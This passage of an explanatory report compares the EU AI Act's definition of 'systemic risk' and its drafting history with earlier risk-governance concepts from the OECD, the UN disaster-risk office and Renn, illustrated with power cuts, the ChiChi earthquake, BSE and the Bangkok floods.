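# Systemic Risk in Risk-Governance Scholarship and in the EU AI Act

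## What the AI Act means by systemic risk and where its wording came from

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI, adopted in 2024. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. This part imposes its heaviest duties on providers (the companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market) whose models are classified as models "with systemic risk".

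Long before the AI Act, economists and bank regulators used "systemic risk" to mean the danger that one failing bank drags others down. A wider usage goes back to a 2003 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does policy research for its members. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) summarises the OECD's meaning as a risk to critical social systems, among them health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent advisory body in Switzerland, and the German sociologist Ortwin Renn took up the idea, which also appears in the UN's reports on disaster risk. These sources differ on details, but they all use the term for roughly the same thing, a threat that spreads through connected systems on which society depends. Below, "the risk-governance concept" means that idea, and "the legal term" means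 systemic risk as the AI Act defines it.

The scholarly and legal meanings of systemic risk may not pick out the same things. In one invented case, an ordinary model sits inside the appointment software of most of a country's hospitals. In another, the most capable model in the world, trained with an enormous amount of computing, has a few hundred users. Someone who had learned about systemic risk from the OECD would worry about the hospitals first, but the Act's classification rule catches the second model much more readily. A question-and-answer text reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), apparently the European Commission's own, shortens the legal term to "risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced" models, a definition that doesn't mention connections between systems. Scholars disagree about whether this is a mistake, a sensible narrowing, or a sign that legislators needed a name for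 something they could not yet describe.

### The definition, the classification rule and the duties

The definition is in Article 3(65). In the official wording, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it has three parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society as a whole.
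- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The value chain runs from the provider of a model through the firms that build on it to the people who use the result. The Act also defines "risk" on its own, in Article 3(2), using the textbook definition of the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

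(This is the wording of 2024. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation on simplifying how the Act takes effect.)

Under *Article 51*, a model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, using criteria listed in an annex. In practice, classification depends largely on computing power. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once the training of a model has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers). The provider must then notify the Commission, but it may also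 argue, as Carey explains, that its model's "specific characteristics" should keep it out of the category. There is a separate dispute about whether computing power is a good proxy for risk.

Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, listed the extra duties a month after negotiators had agreed on them. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, monitor and report serious incidents, take corrective measures, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties are now in Article 55 and add to the documentation and copyright duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. Most of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice, which the CSIS explainer *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes as the rules that put the Act's requirements for these models into practice. The code,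 finalised in July 2025, is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they meet their duties. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, the date that Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) give for this part of the law in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*.

### Some vocabulary, with a power cut

The risk-governance concept comes with a working vocabulary of its own, and a power cut is enough to introduce it.

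When a storm approaches a town, the storm is the *hazard*, the event that could do harm. The *exposure* is whatever lies in its path or depends on something that does, in this case the power lines and the homes, shops and hospital they supply. *Vulnerability* is how badly an exposed thing suffers when the hazard strikes. A hospital with a generator is less vulnerable than a patient at home on an electric breathing machine, although the same lines supply both. These three concepts are nearly enough to assess many everyday risks. An insurer can set a premium by estimating how often storms come, what stands in their way and how much of it breaks.

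Now suppose three lines feed the town, each carrying 60 megawatts and able to carry 100 safely. The storm brings one down. The other two take over its load, carrying 90 each, and the town keeps its power. A few years later, demand has grown and each line carries 70. An equally strong storm brings down the same line. The other two would have to carry 105 each, so their safety switches disconnect them and the whole town loses power.

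The second storm set off a *cascade*, a failure in one part that causes failures in others, which can cause more in turn. The relation between load and damage is *nonlinear*, meaning that the effect is out of proportion to the cause. Demand rose by a sixth, and the loss went from zero to total. At about 67 megawatts per line there is a *tipping point*, a level beyond which a small further change puts the system into a different state that is hard to reverse. Real blackouts are hard to reverse because many power stations need outside electricity to start up, so engineers have to restore the grid piece by piece.

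Two features of this example matter for the AI Act. First, an inspector who examined the two surviving lines separately before the storm would have passed both, because the problem was how much each would have to carry if another failed. Second, the damage spreads beyond the electricity system, as water pumps stop, phone masts run down their batteries, and card payments fail. The 2003 OECD report was about this kind of problem. One phrase in the AI Act's definition, about propagation across the value chain, sounds similar, and the text's history shows that it was added late.

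### How the phrase got into the Act

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no category for systemic risk. It sorted AI by use. It would ban some uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" uses, require transparency for a few others, and place no obligations on the rest. According to Kutterer, the Commission expected the high-risk group to cover no more than 5 to 15% of AI applications. Companies that supplied a model for others to build on would only have to cooperate with the firms downstream. The Commission was thinking of narrow models, each trained for one task such as classifying images, and the arrangement made reasonable sense for those.

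The member states began to reconsider in the Council of the EU before ChatGPT existed. The Council's presidency rotates among them every six months. Slovenia, which held it in late 2021, excluded general-purpose AI from the text. France then drafted a new title of the Act on general-purpose AI, and the Czech presidency secured a common position on 6 December 2022. Even then, the duties applied only to general-purpose systems that might be put to a high-risk use, and a provider could avoid them by forbidding such uses in its terms.

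OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. Gstrein and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The European Parliament was moving more slowly and had time to react. On 14 June 2023 it adopted a position that would require makers of "foundation models" to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. "Foundation models" was the term then used for roughly what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. The Parliament's list already included society-wide harms, and parts of it survive in Article 3(65). But Kutterer dates the Act's category of systemic risk to the negotiations that followed, and Carey also places it late in the drafting.

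By 17 October 2023, the phrase "systemic risk" had appeared in the negotiations in which Parliament, Council and Commission had to merge their positions. It is in a note that the Spanish presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). An annex to the note outlines possible compromises "prepared at technical level". It says that models with very high capabilities, or with emergent capabilities that nobody yet fully understands, deserve more attention "in view of possible systemic risk". The annex gives two examples, a risk to life or public health at large and harm to democratic processes through mass disinformation, but no definition, and it states that knowledge of these risks "is still evolving".

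The October sketch was in one respect closer to the risk-governance concept than anything that came later, because it covered *systems* as well as models. Providers of widely used general-purpose systems, with a suggested threshold of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users, would also have had to assess possible systemic risks, however capable the underlying model was. The drafters also considered judging a model's impact by counting the high-risk applications built on it, and requiring the providers of those applications to register which model they used. This count would have measured dependence directly, and would have picked up the ordinary model in the hospital example. Neither of the two later drafts includes such a count.

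The Commission and the Spanish presidency seem to have proposed the phrase "systemic risk" between them. Kutterer writes that the Commission guided the new provisions, alongside proposals from the presidency, and that the Commission's paper was not public. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise with codes of practice for models with systemic risks. The surviving December draft marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission evidently did the drafting for at least some of the time. This evidence does not show which of the two used the phrase first, or which official chose it.

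The first full definition among these drafts appears in a note the presidency sent the ambassadors on 28 November, under the same title as October's, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The day before, negotiators had ended another meeting without progress on foundation models. France, Germany and Italy opposed the Spanish approach, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The note defines a "systemic risk at Union level" as one specific to high-impact capabilities, "with the potential to cause serious negative impact on products, capital and services" and on society as a whole, including risks to national security, public policy and public health. The definition does not mention spreading.

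The November note also mentions reach, but it makes "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" a test for classifying a model, separate from the test of capability. A model would have passed this test once it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The computing threshold in the note was 10^26 operations, ten times the final figure.

Almost all of this had changed eight days later, in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft of 6 December. It sets the threshold at 10^25, moves reach from the classification tests into the definition of systemic risk, and leaves the figure of 10,000 business users among the criteria for a decision by the authorities. It replaces the line about products, capital and services with actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, rights and society, and adds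 the requirement that the risk can spread at scale across the value chain. The draft still contains traces of the earlier text, such as a clause that refers to models with an impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", although the old point b), on reach, had been removed.

Negotiators reached the political deal on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues describe as a 36-hour marathon. They had settled the rules for these models in the first part of the session. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), written the day before the deal, already describes models above 10^25 operations as automatically "systemic". In the December draft, the risk needed to have a significant impact on the market through both reach and negative effects on health, rights and other areas. Legislators widened this definition after the deal by changing "and" to "or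 due to", so that either is enough in the adopted Act. They did not change the part about capabilities.

The political agreement came less than eight weeks after the October sketch. Kutterer suggests that the need for a quick resolution, the loud public argument over existential risk, and the example of the EU's existing rules for online platforms all probably shaped the outcome. The influence of the platform rules is the easiest to see in the text.

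### Older EU laws with the same words

EU law had used "systemic risk" at least twice before the AI Act. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to monitor the stability of the whole financial system. Article 2(c) of its founding regulation, Regulation 1092/2010, defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system", one "with the potential to have serious negative consequences for the internal market" and for the real economy. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes this 2010 wording.

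The November draft of the AI Act closely resembles the ESRB definition. Both contain "with the potential to" and "serious negative", and the draft's odd trio of "products, capital and services" seems to be an attempt to say "the economy" in the language of the single market. It looks as if someone started from the financial definition and replaced the financial system with AI models. No drafter is on record as having done so, and stock phrases do recur in EU legislation, so this is an inference from wording alone. If it is right, the change also affected what the definition specifies. The ESRB definition names the system that might break and leaves the cause open, whereas the November draft specifies the cause, the capabilities of certain models, and is rather vague about the system. Legislators dropped the shared phrases within days but kept this structure.

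The other precedent is the Digital Services Act of 2022, the EU's law on online platforms, which does not define systemic risk. Article 33 sets out which companies are responsible based on size, covering platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess four groups of systemic risks, which Hacker and colleagues list as the spread of illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, risks to civic discourse and elections, and harms to minors and public well-being. The list is open-ended, and readers have to infer from the examples what makes a risk systemic.

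In practice, whether a risk counts as systemic seems to depend on the size of the audience. Kutterer describes a study of Russian disinformation, published by the Commission in 2023, in which independent authors tried to measure systemic risk on platforms. They combined a judgement of how dangerous a piece of content was in its context with the number of people it reached. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience it needed to count as systemic. This rule is usable, but it is about scale, and nothing in it corresponds to the overloaded power lines. Kutterer thinks the study indicates how the Commission might approach AI models, though she adds that the method cannot carry over directly, because a model's output does not reach the public in the way a platform post does.

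The AI Act's drafters clearly had the Digital Services Act in mind. The October note uses that act's figure of 45 million users and proposes approved outside testers, openly modelled on its "trusted flaggers". The November and December drafts both carry recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) on how the two acts fit together. One of these recitals describes the duty of platforms to deal with "actual or foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes, civic discourse and electoral processes". The phrase "actual or foreseeable negative effects" comes from Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, and the AI Act's definition uses it with "reasonably" added before "foreseeable". Kutterer sees the same model in the structure of the rules, with basic duties for everyone and heavier ones for the biggest platforms or the most capable models.

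Other parts came from a related law, the Digital Markets Act, which governs "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses must go through to reach their customers. One of its tests for a gatekeeper, in Article 3, is "a significant impact on the internal market". The user thresholds that accompany the tests, 45 million end users and 10,000 business users, are the same two figures that appear in the October note. Kutterer also traces the provider's right to argue against being placed in the category back to this law.

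The table sets the words of Article 3(65) beside the places where they, or something close to them, occur earlier.

| Words in Article 3(65) | First of the three drafts to have them | Similar words in older EU law |
|---|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" | 28 November, in the definition | None in the ESRB definition or the Digital Services Act's list |
| "significant impact on the Union market due to their reach" | 28 November, as a test for classification, with "internal market" | "significant impact on the internal market" (Digital Markets Act); "internal market" (ESRB definition) |
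| "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | 6 December, in the definition | "actual or foreseeable negative effects" (Digital Services Act) |
| "propagated at scale across the value chain" | 6 December, in the definition | None in the ESRB definition or the Digital Services Act's list |

The middle of the definition comes largely from the EU's platform laws, while the opening and closing parts are new. The opening part ties the risk to the most advanced models. The closing part is the only one about how harm spreads, and it appears in the last of the three drafts, two days before the deal.

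### No sign of the OECD, the IRGC or the UN

None of the three drafts cites the OECD's work on systemic risk, the IRGC, Renn or the UN's disaster-risk reports in its provisions on general-purpose models. One passage in the December draft might have come from any of them. It appears near the end of a long recital, now *Recital 110* of the Act, and warns that a single event "could lead to a chain reaction" affecting a whole city, field of activity or community. The recital credits its list of risks to unnamed "international approaches". The wording matches, almost phrase for phrase, the voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7 governments had issued five weeks earlier, on 30 October 2023. The chain-reaction warning therefore seems to have reached the Act through AI diplomacy.

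This evidence is limited, because three drafts from seven weeks of bargaining are a small part of a file that was open for three years, and negotiating texts rarely cite scholarship. An official who had read the OECD report could have suggested the phrase in a meeting without leaving a record. But the similarities all point to finance, platform law and the G7, and nothing in the drafts requires another source to explain it.

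This report therefore compares the legal term with the risk-governance concept of the same name, without claiming that one descends from the other. The Act's drafters may never have consulted risk-governance scholarship, so it would be unfair to accuse them of misquoting it. It is still reasonable to ask whether risk-governance scholars had noticed something about connected systems that a law on systemic risk needs to take into account.

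## The OECD and UN reports: damage to the systems that society depends on

In 1999 and 2000 the OECD's International Futures Programme, a unit that studies long-term trends, planned a project on large disasters. Specialists had mostly studied floods, nuclear accidents and epidemics separately, and words like "hazard" and "vulnerability" had different meanings in different fields. The project ran from 2000 to 2002 and examined these risks together. Its steering group had members from 19 government bodies, seven companies and three international organisations. The OECD published the results in *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003), whose principal author was Reza Lahidji.

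### A definition that starts from the damage

Lahidji and his colleagues called a risk systemic if it "affects the systems on which society depends". They needed a term for what a flood and a food scare might have in common. Car accidents kill a great many people, but they fall outside the definition because each crash has little effect on society beyond those involved.

The definition specifies what is damaged but allows any cause. The project covered natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, food safety and terrorism, which have no common cause.

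The definition is also loose. Read literally, it covers a broken lift in a hospital, because it sets no minimum for the damage. It does not mention spreading, although much of the study is about how damage spreads. Renn later criticised the definition, and the study's own statistics illustrate how loose it is. The team charted disasters since 1950 as evidence that major risks were growing, using a database that includes any event that killed at least ten people or affected at least a hundred. An event of that size is far too small to disable a country's transport or health care. The OECD warned that better record-keeping explained part of the rise. Although the charts are decent evidence that recorded disasters had become more frequent and more expensive, they only weakly support the idea that vital systems had become more fragile.

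The OECD report excluded threats to financial markets, even though finance was the one field in which "systemic risk" was already a standard term. It also excluded inflation, unsustainable public finances and political instability. It discussed insurers mainly as companies that have to pay for disasters. Seven years later, the EU law that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defined systemic risk for finance alone.

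The OECD study defines risk as a combination of the probability of a hazard and the vulnerability of whatever it strikes, and it counts exposure as part of vulnerability. Two tropical storms suggest why the study focuses mostly on vulnerability. Hurricane Andrew killed 38 people in the United States and the Bahamas in 1992 and cost close to 30 billion dollars. Cyclone Gorky had killed 138,000 people in Bangladesh the year before. The study attributes the lower death tolls in rich countries to better building, health care and emergency services, though financial losses there have grown. People can do little about the wind, but they decide where and how to build, and the study is mainly about the combined effect of such decisions.

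### Four forces and five problems

The OECD expected four kinds of change to alter risks over the following decades, including demographic and environmental change. World population would grow from 6 to 9 billion by 2050, with nearly all the extra people living in the cities of poorer countries. Of the 50 fastest-growing cities, 40 were in earthquake zones. Populations would also age, which makes epidemics more dangerous. Environmental change would bring more extreme weather, scarcer water and fewer species.

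The third force was technology. In 2003 the team worried about biotechnology, robotics, nanotechnology and the transplanting of animal organs into people. It expected these technologies to enter almost every sector, and feared that some would be easy to obtain once developed, with unpredictable long-term effects. The fourth force was social and economic. Competition favoured bigger firms and plants, poverty persisted, and governments had privatised many services without always settling who was now in charge of safety.

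From these changes the OECD derived five problems for people who manage risks:

- Risks would become more complex as people, goods and information moved about more.
- Populations, production and assets would become more concentrated.
- Past records would become a poorer guide to the future.
- Responsibility for safety would be harder to locate.
- The public's reaction to a hazard would increasingly form part of the damage.

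The first two come closest to the overloaded power lines described earlier, and the study's most distinctive arguments concern them.

### Connectedness

The OECD uses "complexity" to mean the number of possible interactions that can affect whether a hazard strikes and what happens afterwards. This number grows faster than the system does, so no safety team can check every interaction in a large system. Ten components can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, not counting groups of three or more.

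The study draws on *Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, to describe the consequences. In Perrow's view, a serious accident often begins with two or more failures that designers had foreseen separately but not in combination. Operators then see readings that fit no situation they know, and they may misinterpret the readings and make a "correction" that worsens the problem. Parts that look independent can also fail together because they share surroundings, which engineers call a common cause.

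France had an accident of this kind on 26 and 27 December 1999, when two storms damaged the electricity grid in almost every region. The electricity company, EDF, had planned for trouble in one region at a time. Close to 10 million people, about 17% of the population, lost power. Repairs took much longer than they should have because the storms had also disrupted transport. International connections helped, as 2,000 technicians from 17 countries took part in the repairs. The OECD says that satellites, phones and trade make it easier to warn people and send help, but also help harm spread.

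The study's best example of such a route begins with a magnitude 7.6 earthquake near the town of ChiChi, Taiwan, on 21 September 1999. The earthquake stopped production at nearby memory-chip plants. It also disabled a transmission tower and a switching station, which cut power to a science park at Hsinchu, 110 kilometres from ChiChi. The park, whose 30 companies produced a significant share of the world's semiconductors, closed for several days at a cost of up to 100 million dollars a day. Meanwhile wholesalers, who did not know how bad the damage was, started hoarding memory chips. The open-market price at least quadrupled, although the plants around ChiChi were out of action for only two weeks.

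The harm began as broken equipment, then spread along a power line, and finally spread through buyers' guesses about what other buyers would do. A survey of how well the chip factories could withstand an earthquake would have identified only the first of these steps. The OECD calls the episode a near miss because it estimates that an earthquake centred on Hsinchu would have disrupted the chip supply for months.

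According to the study, damage was highly unlikely to reach every part of a network, partly because designs had improved. The study focused on a few critical points, like the switching station, whose failure has large effects downstream, and recommended finding and protecting them.

### Concentration

Connections spread damage, and concentration increases the damage a single event can do by putting more in one place. The OECD says that concentration "aggregates risks". In its simplest example, an accident to an oil supertanker does more damage than an accident to one of several smaller ships that are equally safe and have the same total capacity as the supertanker.

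However, using several ships also means more accidents. Suppose a company can send 200,000 tonnes of oil in one ship or split it equally among ten, and that every ship has a 1% chance of sinking. The average loss is 2,000 tonnes either way. With one ship, the company has a 1% chance of losing all the oil, while with ten it has nearly a 10% chance of losing at least one ship but almost no chance of losing them all. Concentrating the oil in one ship therefore replaces fairly frequent small losses with a rare large one, and a company that cared only about its average loss would have no reason to prefer ten ships.

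The OECD has reason to be concerned about concentration, because rescue services, backup facilities and insurance funds all have limits. Suppose the coastguard can deal with a spill of up to 40,000 tonnes. The ten small ships would overwhelm it only if at least three of them sank, and the chance of that is about one in 9,000. The chance that the single ship would overwhelm it is one in a hundred. Concentration can therefore make an unmanageable spill much more likely, even when the average amount of spilt oil stays the same.

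The calculation assumes that the ten ships sink independently of one another. That assumption does not hold in another of the study's examples, information networks, which the OECD says are more vulnerable to a fault or a virus if they all use the same software. Even if a thousand companies each run a separate network, one flaw in the shared software could stop them all at once, so the risk from that flaw is as concentrated as it would be with a single supertanker.

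Farming has the same problem when a few high-yield crops replace many traditional ones. The study says that a greater variety of species makes an ecosystem more stable because it increases the number of possible interactions, but elsewhere it treats more interactions as a source of danger. Both can be true, since an interaction may provide an alternative when another fails, or it may spread the failure. Counting interactions doesn't distinguish between these effects.

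The attacks of 11 September 2001 revealed a concentration of risk that insurers had not known about. They had treated property, aviation, life, liability and business interruption as separate lines of business, but the attacks led to claims on all of them at once. The OECD put the insured losses at 40 to 50 billion dollars, when the total capital of the world's reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers) was about 125 billion. Reinsurers then announced that they would exclude terrorism from future commercial cover, just when their customers most wanted protection.

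Concentration also has advantages, because large units are often more efficient and a larger ship may justify better safety equipment. The OECD accepted that risk need not rise with scale if safety improves enough. But it doubted that companies would make those improvements unprompted, because they pay for safety at once and see the benefits much later.

### What ordinary risk assessment misses

Analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a harmful event by the value of its consequences. Toxicologists, for instance, find the highest dose of a substance that has no observed effect on laboratory animals. They divide this dose by a safety factor, because people differ from animals and from each other, to get a daily intake that regulators can allow. This method works reasonably well for one substance, one route into the body and one kind of harm.

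The OECD criticizes most assessments for following this pattern even where it doesn't fit. They assume a roughly linear path from one known source to one endpoint and treat the system as closed. These assumptions don't suit some pesticides and heavy metals, which build up in the environment, reach unexpected places and may combine with other substances. Effects can also be nonlinear. By one estimate in the study, a 10% increase in the speed of a 200 km/h wind can raise the damage by 150%.

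Relying on past records also causes problems. The January 1998 ice storm in Quebec left 100 millimetres of freezing rain, though specialists had estimated the once-a-century level at 15 millimetres. The study also notes that a small shift in an average can greatly increase the frequency of extremes. Suppose that a river's highest level each year follows a bell curve, and that engineers build a wall to withstand a once-in-a-century flood. If the average level rises by half a standard deviation (half the typical year-to-year variation), water will come over the wall about once in thirty years. Anyone who relies on the old records will build the wall too low, even though those records are still accurate.

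The OECD looked for a better method among analysts of nuclear power stations. These analysts list the ways each component can fail, trace the chain of events that could follow, and attach a probability to each step. The OECD recommends this attention to chains of events as a framework for major risks in general. But the method depends on the system having a limited number of parts and known boundaries. When the analysts extended their work from the reactor core to the surrounding area, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, they had to use simpler methods that did not formally include how people would respond. The OECD concedes that in open systems even identifying the relevant variables can be nearly impossible. Its advice to think in terms of systems is sound, but there is no complete list of a society's parts, and the study does not suggest what to use instead.

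### Beef, and the cost of lost trust

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is the OECD's main example of indirect losses that exceed the direct ones. On 20 March 1996 the British government announced ten cases of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and said that infected beef was the most likely cause. The OECD counted the sick cattle and a small number of human deaths as the direct harm.

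The indirect harm reached countries that believed they were free of BSE. The share of surveyed German housewives who said they did not eat beef rose from 9% in October 1994 to 13% in March 1996, before the announcement, and to 32% by August, while German officials were still insisting that the country had no BSE. By 2003 the total cost to the British and German economies had reached billions of euros, and people in both countries had lost confidence in the authorities responsible for food.

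Kerstin Dressel, who wrote the account on which the OECD relies, traces much of this loss of confidence to the years before 1996. Britain had already had food scares over salmonella and listeria, and the government badly wanted to avoid another. Since 1988 the agriculture ministry had controlled nearly all the infectious material available for research, and scientists needed its permission to do experiments and publish the results. Those who suspected a danger to people could rarely get the material to test for it. German policy makers rejected calls for a monitoring programme, saying there was nothing to monitor.

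If the public's reaction counts as part of the damage, the seriousness of a risk depends partly on what people believe, and a false rumour about food could qualify as systemic. The OECD seems prepared to accept this, since it advises governments to treat public trust as irreplaceable. The study sometimes describes such reactions as out of proportion to the physical danger. This is a little unfair to the shoppers in the beef case, who had just learned that official reassurances were wrong and had no good way of knowing how wrong they were.

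### What the OECD recommended

The OECD recommended diversity as a remedy for concentration. Governments could use public purchasing and competition policy to keep several suppliers in business, and count vulnerability as a cost when planning infrastructure. This would make some services more expensive in ordinary years.

Redundancy, meaning spare capacity that takes over when something fails, has the same drawback. At the time of the study, 20 centres managed long-distance air traffic in the United States. Each could work independently, so a security incident at one could not spread to the rest, but the authorities were under pressure to link them to improve efficiency. The OECD feared that tighter budgets would remove such spare capacity across the economy, because its benefits are invisible until an accident happens.

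The study's discussion of responsibility starts from the finding that investigators attributed some 80% of accidents in complex industrial systems to human error, usually by a pilot, driver or other person at the controls. They tended to play down organisational causes, which are harder to prove and more likely to cause disputes. The OECD wanted governments to set out the duties of operators, contractors and regulators precisely, and to make those who create a risk bear its costs. It saw a large role for insurers and self-regulation, alongside ordinary controls. In its view, direct state command suits cases where the state knows more about the risk than anyone else.

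When many people contribute to a risk, it is hard to make them bear its costs. International agreements on nuclear accidents address this through *channelling*, which makes the plant's operator liable even if a supplier's mistake contributed to the accident. Victims know whom to sue and do not have to prove fault. In exchange, countries may cap what the operator pays. The OECD notes that some of these caps had been several orders of magnitude below the likely damage from a large accident. With a low cap, most of the loss still falls on the victims or the state.

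The study's last group of remedies was international, because infections and hazardous goods cross borders. The study proposed shared monitoring and the transfer of knowledge to poorer countries, and warned that a global surveillance network is limited by the quality of the national systems that supply its data. The OECD also offered to review the risk policies of individual member countries that volunteered.

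### The UN's version and the Bangkok floods

*Systemic risks, the Sendai Framework and the 2030 Agenda* is the second chapter of the 2019 Global Assessment Report, a regular report on disasters from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). The Sendai Framework is the UN's 2015 agreement on reducing disaster losses, and the 2030 Agenda is its programme of development goals.

UNDRR compares the traditional view of risk to looking down on the Himalayas from above the clouds. The peaks look separate, and people have named each one, but they are connected below the clouds. Some important mountains don't reach the clouds, so nobody has named them. UNDRR's examples of these hidden risks include failures in food systems, computer networks and finance.

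UNDRR keeps the usual components of risk, which are hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and adds a stricter idea of what makes a risk systemic. When such a risk materializes, UNDRR says, the whole system breaks down or at least malfunctions badly. Analysts cannot measure the risk by assessing the parts separately and adding up the results. They need to know which parts interact, how strongly, and what kind of event might set them off.

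UNDRR also gives more attention to time than the OECD did. The amount of harm depends on how severe the first event is and on how quickly the parts of the system affect one another. Suppose a factory abroad stops making a component for two weeks. A customer with three weeks' supply may never notice, but one that keeps only two days' supply to save money will stop work on the third day, and its own customers will then stop too.

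UNDRR illustrates its categories of hazard, exposure and vulnerability with the 2011 floods in and around Bangkok. The hazard was the water. The exposure came from having many small companies, which made parts for manufacturers elsewhere in Asia, in a delta city close to sea level. These companies were vulnerable because some kept delicate equipment on the ground floor, and few had suitable insurance, an emergency plan or other premises to move to.

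The damage then went through several stages:

1. The flood damaged factories, cut off their electricity and kept staff from reaching them.
2. Suppliers stopped delivering components, including those whose buildings were dry but had no power.
3. Manufacturers in Japan and other countries ran short of parts, far from any floodwater.
4. Many of the small companies without access to capital or recovery loans never reopened.

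Flood maps of Bangkok would have helped with the first stage, but the third depended on Japanese manufacturers needing parts from Thailand that they could not quickly get elsewhere. UNDRR says that such risks look obvious in hindsight, though few people saw them clearly beforehand.

This is also why UNDRR speaks of "the systemic risks we create". Before the flood, people had chosen to build in the delta, to buy from suppliers there and to go without insurance. Many of these choices were probably sensible for the people who made them. A small company that pays for a second site, for example, may lose business to one that doesn't. On this view, the way a country develops can make it poorer in the long run, because each disaster destroys some of the gains.

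A survey of small businesses in the Philippines, part of a project that began in 2015, found similar habits. The owners knew about storms and earthquakes, but few had plans or insurance adequate for a major one, and they had not considered how disasters elsewhere might affect them. Most said they recovered by working longer hours, often with informal loans. According to UNDRR, they started again after every disaster with more debt. Such businesses make up over 99% of the country's firms and provide nearly 63% of its jobs, so their individual weaknesses together make the country vulnerable.

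Several Philippine agencies dealt with small businesses, finance, disasters or climate, but no clear arrangement coordinated them. UNDRR says the problem concerned everyone but nobody took responsibility for it. In July 2016 government bodies and business associations set up a joint group to coordinate the work, and a private foundation in the group has trained around 7,000 business owners in planning for disruption. UNDRR presents this as a success, but the number trained measures only effort. Whether the businesses cope any better could be seen only in a later disaster.

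For larger systems, UNDRR wants institutions that look at the whole network and its critical points, and a "principle of collective responsibility" for those who make decisions in it. Its practical reason is that people often cannot identify who caused a systemic failure or hold anyone liable for it. It has also begun work on a Global Risk Assessment Framework, a shared method for studying how risks interact. UNDRR discusses AI as an aid to this kind of work. It hopes that "appropriately designed artificial intelligence" can support people's own understanding of their circumstances, and it does not present AI there as a source of systemic risk.

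### Where the two accounts agree and differ

The OECD and the UN both care about the systems that people depend on, and think that the way societies develop has made those systems easier to damage. Neither limits systemic risk to one kind of cause, so the ordinary AI model in the hospital example could concern them both.

The OECD's concept covers events that affect a vital system, while UNDRR has in mind the breakdown of the system as a whole. A power cut that closes a few hospitals for an afternoon would count under the OECD's concept but probably not under UNDRR's. However, UNDRR includes the financial system, which the OECD excluded.

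The OECD and UNDRR disagree more deeply about measurement. The OECD found serious faults in risk assessment but wanted to repair it. It recommended weighing costs against benefits to find an acceptable level of risk, while granting that uncertainty and people's values sometimes make this impossible. UNDRR suspects that the effects of global connections "may be beyond human measurement or management", and says the idea of risk gives people an illusion of control. This is hard to reconcile with its plan for a global assessment framework, unless the framework is meant to help people notice connections rather than quantify them.

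The reports differ in the same way on responsibility. The OECD wants the law to state who must do what, and blames several large accidents partly on a failure to do so. UNDRR wants responsibility to be collective, although its own Philippine example shows how easily a shared problem can end up with no one taking responsibility for it. Someone drafting a law would find the OECD's version easier to use, but in a case like Bangkok would still have to choose whether to hold responsible the small company with its machines on the ground floor, the buyer in Japan with no second supplier, or the officials who let both of them build up the risk.

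## Renn and the IRGC: a kind of risk defined by how it behaves

Ortwin Renn contributed a paper to the OECD's disaster project in 2002, but he later came to think the project's definition of systemic risk was little more than a hint. The OECD based its definition on the damage, while Renn and the IRGC, whose general framework of 2005 he largely wrote, base theirs on how a risk behaves. They consider, for example, whether its effects stay in one place and in proportion to their cause. They hold that systemic risks differ in kind from conventional ones, and that methods that have worked well on conventional risks will not work on them.

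In *Systemic Risks*, Renn (2016) illustrates conventional risk with a fire at a school. Sprinklers and fire drills make serious injuries unlikely, insurance pays for the building, and lessons resume within a few days. Analysts can list what might go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. According to the research agenda *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, this framing assumes a bounded system, traceable consequences and quantifiable uncertainties. A school fire meets those conditions, as do most accidents at work. Renn points out that fatal workplace accidents in Germany fell from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014.

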